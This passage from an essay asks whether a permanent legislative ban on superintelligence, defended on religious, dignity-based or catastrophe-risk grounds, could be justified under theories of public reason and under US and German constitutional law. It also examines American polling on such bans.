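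Others think the popes already ask for too much. In November 2025 the investor Marc Andreessen answered Leo's appeal for moral discernment in technology with a mocking picture, which he deleted after other people in the industry objected. Peter Thiel has argued that Leo's rules would slow only the West, and JD Vance, the American vice-president and a Catholic, has made a milder version of that argument. When asked in May 2025 whether the government could pause AI if it became dangerous, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. In the same interview he said that the Church, unlike the American government, is equipped to give moral leadership on AI. Leo has since asked governments for binding rules, which he can't make himself.

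## Religious reasons and the law of a plural society

If a parliament banned superintelligence at a pope's request, the ban would also apply to atheists, Hindus and Mormon transhumanists who hope technology will help to raise the dead. Someone who rejected every religious reason for the ban could still go to prison for breaking it. Philosophers and judges have long disagreed about when a democracy may treat people this way, usually when discussing abortion or school prayer.

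Suppose a legislator introduces a bill that reads, "Nobody may build or operate a superintelligence. This prohibition has no exceptions and no end date." She could defend it by appealing to the image of God, to a secular idea of human dignity, or to the risk of catastrophe.

A later parliament could repeal her law, so it would be permanent only in a limited sense. American Protestants helped put a ban on alcohol into the Constitution, and it stayed in force for less than fourteen years. Still, her bill includes no condition that would end its ban, which is as close as an ordinary legislature can come to permanent renunciation.

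### What believers may say in politics

The American philosopher John Rawls thought that citizens owe one another reasons they could all reasonably accept, such as appeals to freedom, equality or public safety. He called this public reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason*, he regarded giving such reasons as a moral duty that the law should not enforce. The duty applies most strictly to judges, officials and candidates, and does not apply to what people say in church or at a university. Rawls also thought people could bring religious arguments into politics at any time, provided they give adequate public reasons in due course, a condition known as the proviso.

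He confined the duty to constitutional essentials, such as voting rights and basic liberties, and to matters of basic justice, such as the distribution of wealth. On other subjects, he thought legislators could vote according to their faith. The legal scholar Kent Greenawalt doubted that anyone could draw this line, because nearly everything a government does affects somebody's rights or income. A ban on superintelligence is hard to classify. It looks like ordinary safety law, similar to a rule about pesticides, but it is a matter of basic justice if the machine's owner could dominate everyone else.

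The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas thought Rawls asked too much of ordinary believers, some of whom can't find secular words for what they believe. He would let them argue in religious language in newspapers and at rallies, and he expected secular citizens to help translate their arguments into secular terms. But only secular reasons would count in parliaments, courts and ministries. He wanted the presiding officer of a parliament to be able to strike religious justifications from the official record.

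The Protestant philosopher Nicholas Wolterstorff rejected limits of this kind. He argued that many believers think God requires them to base their political decisions on their faith, so a rule against doing so is not neutral between them and their secular neighbours. Christopher Eberle took a similar view in *Religious Conviction in Liberal Politics* (2002), but added that a believer has a duty to look sincerely for reasons that other citizens could accept. If she finds none, she may vote for the law anyway.

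Critics also worry that people will end up with bad laws if they may not appeal to the whole truth. Rawls's defenders answer that a society can limit which reasons people appeal to and still care about the truth, just as courts exclude hearsay but still care who committed the crime.

Rawls wanted citizens to justify laws with reasons they share. Philosophers who defend convergence allow citizens to support the same law for different reasons, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* explains. Gerald Gaus developed the idea, and *Convergence and Consensus in Public Reason* (Vallier 2010) defends it against the demand for shared reasons. On this view, a Muslim may support a law because of the Quran while an atheist supports it because of the crime figures. But a law is justified only if every citizen has a sufficient reason of their own to accept it. If some reasonable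 people would be better off with no law, the others may not impose it on them.

### The bill defended three ways

| Defence of the bill | Rawls | Habermas | Wolterstorff and Eberle | Gaus and Vallier | What remains of "never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image of God | Needs public reasons as well, if basic justice is at stake | Allowed in public debate, but not as an official reason | Allowed | Counts only for those who believe it | All of it, if the theology is sound |
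| Human dignity in secular terms | Passes if it rests on equal citizenship | Passes | Allowed | Counts for those who accept it | A permanent limit on what machines may decide |
| Risk of catastrophe | Passes, with a difficulty about disputed science | Passes | Allowed | The widest appeal, but not for a permanent ban | "Not yet" |

In a 2004 discussion with Joseph Ratzinger, the future Benedict XVI, Habermas said that philosophers had rescued the content of the doctrine of the image of God by translating it into the equal dignity of all human beings. But equal dignity is about how people compare with one another. It forbids anyone to treat a cleaner as worth less than a surgeon, but it doesn't address whether a machine may outdo them both. The translation leaves out humanity's special place in creation, which is the part of the doctrine that an opponent of superintelligence most needs.

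In a speech three years earlier, Habermas had drawn a more specific argument from Genesis. He suggested that God can make human beings and leave them free, but that a person who fixed another person's genes would take a power over him that no equal should have. This translation supports a lasting rule against designing people, much like the one Jones defended. The argument doesn't apply to superintelligence, because the engineers would not be designing a human being.

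The legislator could instead argue that free and equal citizens should answer only to one another, and that nobody should have to obey a machine that nobody can hold to account. Rawls could accept this argument because it doesn't depend on theology. It would justify a permanent ban on government by machine, but her bill also forbids a superintelligence that only proves theorems, which the argument doesn't cover.

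Indian law shows how a religious prohibition can narrow when it is put in secular terms. Many Hindus revere cattle, but the Indian constitution deals with cow slaughter in an article about running agriculture "on modern and scientific lines". When Muslim butchers challenged several state bans in 1958, the Supreme Court upheld the total ban on killing cows. But it said states could protect bulls and bullocks only while the animals were still useful for breeding or work, a distinction a devout Hindu does not make. In 2005 the court reversed the limit on bulls and bullocks and allowed a total ban, partly because old animals still produce dung for fuel and fertiliser. A legislator could extend the argument from catastrophe in the same way to cover a superintelligence that everyone knew to be safe, but her opponents would reasonably suspect that safety was no longer her real reason.

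Even a sincere argument from catastrophe faces a difficulty under Rawls's rules, because *Political Liberalism* (1993) admits the conclusions of science only "when these are not controversial". The legislator can reply that computer scientists undisputedly disagree about the danger, and that a government may require precautions while they are divided. This is a good reply, but it would justify a ban only while serious doubt remained. To keep the words "no end date", she would have to claim that no future evidence could be good enough. An evangelical who thinks sin corrupts everyone's judgment might agree, but a secular citizen has no particular reason to.

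Convergence seems more promising, because a rabbi who believes in the image of God, a trade unionist worried about jobs and a computer scientist worried about extinction could all vote for the bill. But a woman with an inherited disease might want a superintelligence to find a cure. She has good reason to accept a ban only while the machine might kill her. The bill as drafted would continue the ban after that danger had passed, so on Gaus's theory she can defeat it. An investor who thinks the danger is imaginary might object even to a temporary ban. Gaus would disregard objections that rested on ignorance or bad reasoning, but some well-informed people share the investor's opinion.

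Judges would also find it hard to interpret a law whose supporters shared no reasons for it, an objection to convergence that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records. Suppose a company asked a court whether the ban covered a system that was only arguably superintelligent but demonstrably harmless. The computer scientist would say that the law had no purpose in such a case, while the rabbi would say that it was meant for exactly such cases.

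### Abolition and civil rights

The best argument for Wolterstorff's side comes from history. Quakers and evangelicals led much of the campaign against slavery, and many of them simply called it a sin. In his 1963 letter from Birmingham jail, Martin Luther King cited Augustine and Aquinas and defined a just law as one that agrees with the law of God. If the rules of public reason would have barred him from arguing this way, the rules are flawed.

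Rawls thought his proviso, which allows religious arguments in politics if public reasons are also given in due course, would not have silenced Martin Luther King or the abolitionists. King satisfied it because he also appealed to the Constitution and argued that a law is unjust if a majority imposes it on a minority but doesn't obey it itself. Slaveholders quoted the Bible too, and the abolitionists might have lost a debate confined to scripture. But this defence doesn't help a believer whose only reason is religious, because it depends on King having had public reasons to give.

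The abolitionists' success also shows that a religious argument for a permanent ban can be restated in secular terms. The Thirteenth Amendment, ratified in 1865, forbids slavery except as punishment for a crime, and it has no end date. Americans didn't need theology to understand why, because former slaves such as Frederick Douglass could tell them what slaveholders did to people. Opponents of a safe superintelligence can't point to anyone its builders have wronged. Catholic moralists may condemn an act that has no victim, but a legislator will find it much harder to persuade people outside the Church that such an act should be banned.

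Leo XIV wants to persuade all people of goodwill, whom he addresses in paragraphs 2 and 18 of *Magnifica Humanitas* while keeping church and state distinct. Patrick Brennan, a Catholic legal scholar quoted in Villanova University's *Pope Leo XIV Releases First Encyclical, “Magnifica Humanitas”*, says that Leo XIII and his successors translated Catholic principles "into a vocabulary that would be intelligible to the larger world". Some of the encyclical translates easily. An atheist who believes in conscience and responsibility can accept that no machine should decide to kill. He would have more trouble with the sentence about humanity never being surpassed, since Leo XIV's explanation of how people properly go beyond themselves depends on grace. The pope can teach that sentence to everyone, but because he keeps church and state distinct, he can't expect a parliament to enact it on his authority.

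### What judges would ask

American judges ask whether a law establishes a religion, which the First Amendment forbids. They don't enforce Rawls's duty. In *Harris v. McRae* (1980), the Supreme Court considered a law that barred federal funding for most abortions for poor women. Its opponents said that Congress had enacted Catholic doctrine. The justices answered that a law is not unconstitutional just because it "happens to coincide or harmonize with the tenets of some or all religions", and noted that governments may outlaw theft even though Judaism and Christianity also forbid it. So the legislator's bill could match the teachings of every church in the country and still be valid.

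Her reasons for proposing it used to matter more. Under the test the Court set out in *Lemon v. Kurtzman* (1971), a law needed a secular purpose. In 1987 the justices struck down a Louisiana law that required state schools to teach creation science if they taught evolution, because they did not believe the state's claim that the law was meant to protect academic freedom. Under that test, a bill defended only by appeal to the image of God would have been at serious risk of being struck down, though a sincere finding about the risk of catastrophe would probably have saved it.

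The Court has since given up the *Lemon* test. In *Kennedy v. Bremerton School District* (2022), six of the nine justices sided with a football coach whose school district had suspended him for praying on the field after games. They told judges to rely on historical practices and understandings instead of the test. The case was about one man's prayer, not the purpose of a law, so it remains unclear whether a purely religious purpose would still make a law invalid. But a ban on building a machine has little in common with the established churches of the eighteenth century, which could tax people and fine them for missing services. The bill would probably survive this kind of challenge today, whichever defence the legislator chose. A company trying to defeat it might do better to argue that writing software is a form of speech.

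German law treats dignity very differently. The first article of the German constitution declares human dignity inviolable, and another article forbids parliament to amend that principle. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner, because killing the passengers to save people on the ground would treat the passengers as objects. Officials in Bonn had gone further in 1994 by banning a game in which players shot at one another with laser guns. The players had consented and nobody got hurt, but German judges agreed that playing at killing violated human dignity. The European Court of Justice accepted the ban in 2004, although the same game was lawful in Britain.

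A German opponent of superintelligence could therefore argue from dignity without showing any harm. She would have to convince the judges that building the machine treats somebody as an object, which would be easier if it sentenced prisoners than if it designed antibiotics. If they agreed, even a unanimous parliament could not permit the machine, and the law would come much closer to a permanent ban than an American statute could.

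### What the polls measure

*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (Bryson Gillette, 2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025. It described "superhuman AI" as far exceeding the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks, and mentioned enormous benefits and extreme risks. Thirty per cent said that nobody should ever develop it. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, a further 34 per cent would allow it only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe.

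Campaigners often add these figures together. The Future of Life Institute states in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) that its 64 per cent includes people who chose "never". Hardin's press release gives the same number as the share who want to wait for scientific agreement, although nearly half of them chose "never". But some of those who chose "never" may only have meant that they didn't expect superhuman AI to become safe, since the question did not ask them to assume that it was.

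Other pollsters have found similar majorities for different policies. In a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,118 Americans, reported in Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?*, 63 per cent of voters said that regulation should actively prevent superintelligence. In Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025), 67 per cent of 1,509 adults favoured a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations were in place. About two in three Americans seem to support whichever restraint a pollster proposes, short of stopping AI altogether. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a September survey of 2,051 adults, found that very few wanted to stop it and most would rather slow it down.

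There is little evidence about the religion of people who would forbid or delay superhuman AI. Bryson Gillette's profile of them covers age, sex, race and politics but not faith. Business Insider reported that evangelicals were among those most worried about AI in a 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll. The American Bible Society surveyed 2,506 adults in January 2024, according to The Christian Post's *Practicing Christians, Scripture engaged more skeptical of AI than general public* (2024). When asked whether the bad in AI outweighs the good, practising Christians had an average agreement score of 3.4, compared with 2.9 for non-Christians, according to Christian Today's *Practising Christians more sceptical of artificial intelligence*. The difference is modest, and none of these questions was about a ban.

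The best evidence on whether religious ideas can persuade outsiders comes from YouGov (2026), which showed Americans statements about AI without saying who made them. Two were from Pope Leo. Eighty-three per cent agreed that AI cannot know what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean, and 61 per cent agreed that people can embrace AI to relieve suffering as long as they don't abandon their capacity for relationship and love. People who disliked the pope agreed with his ideas about as often as people who liked him. His claims therefore win wide agreement without his name, but neither of these two supports a ban.

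In the same survey, only 22 per cent agreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky that if anybody builds superintelligence, everyone on earth will die, and 50 per cent disagreed. Yet 73 per cent said they were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A legislator who cites the risk of catastrophe would do better to call it a serious possibility than a certainty.

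These majorities fall well short of what Gaus requires, because 16 per cent of Bryson Gillette's respondents would let companies develop superhuman AI in the normal way or as fast as possible. The survey may not even show a looser convergence, in which different people back one policy for different reasons. Sixty-six per cent thought possible extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, 65 per cent said the same about machines replacing human decision-making, and 61 per cent about the transformation of human society and values. These figures are so close that many people probably accepted all three reasons.

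If a ban passed and scientists later confirmed that superintelligence was safe, the people who had wanted to wait would have their condition met, and the 30 per cent who chose "never" could not keep the ban in force by themselves. If the ban followed the Statement on Superintelligence, they might still delay its end, because the Statement also requires strong public buy-in. A government could hardly claim to have that while three in ten citizens rejected superintelligence outright.
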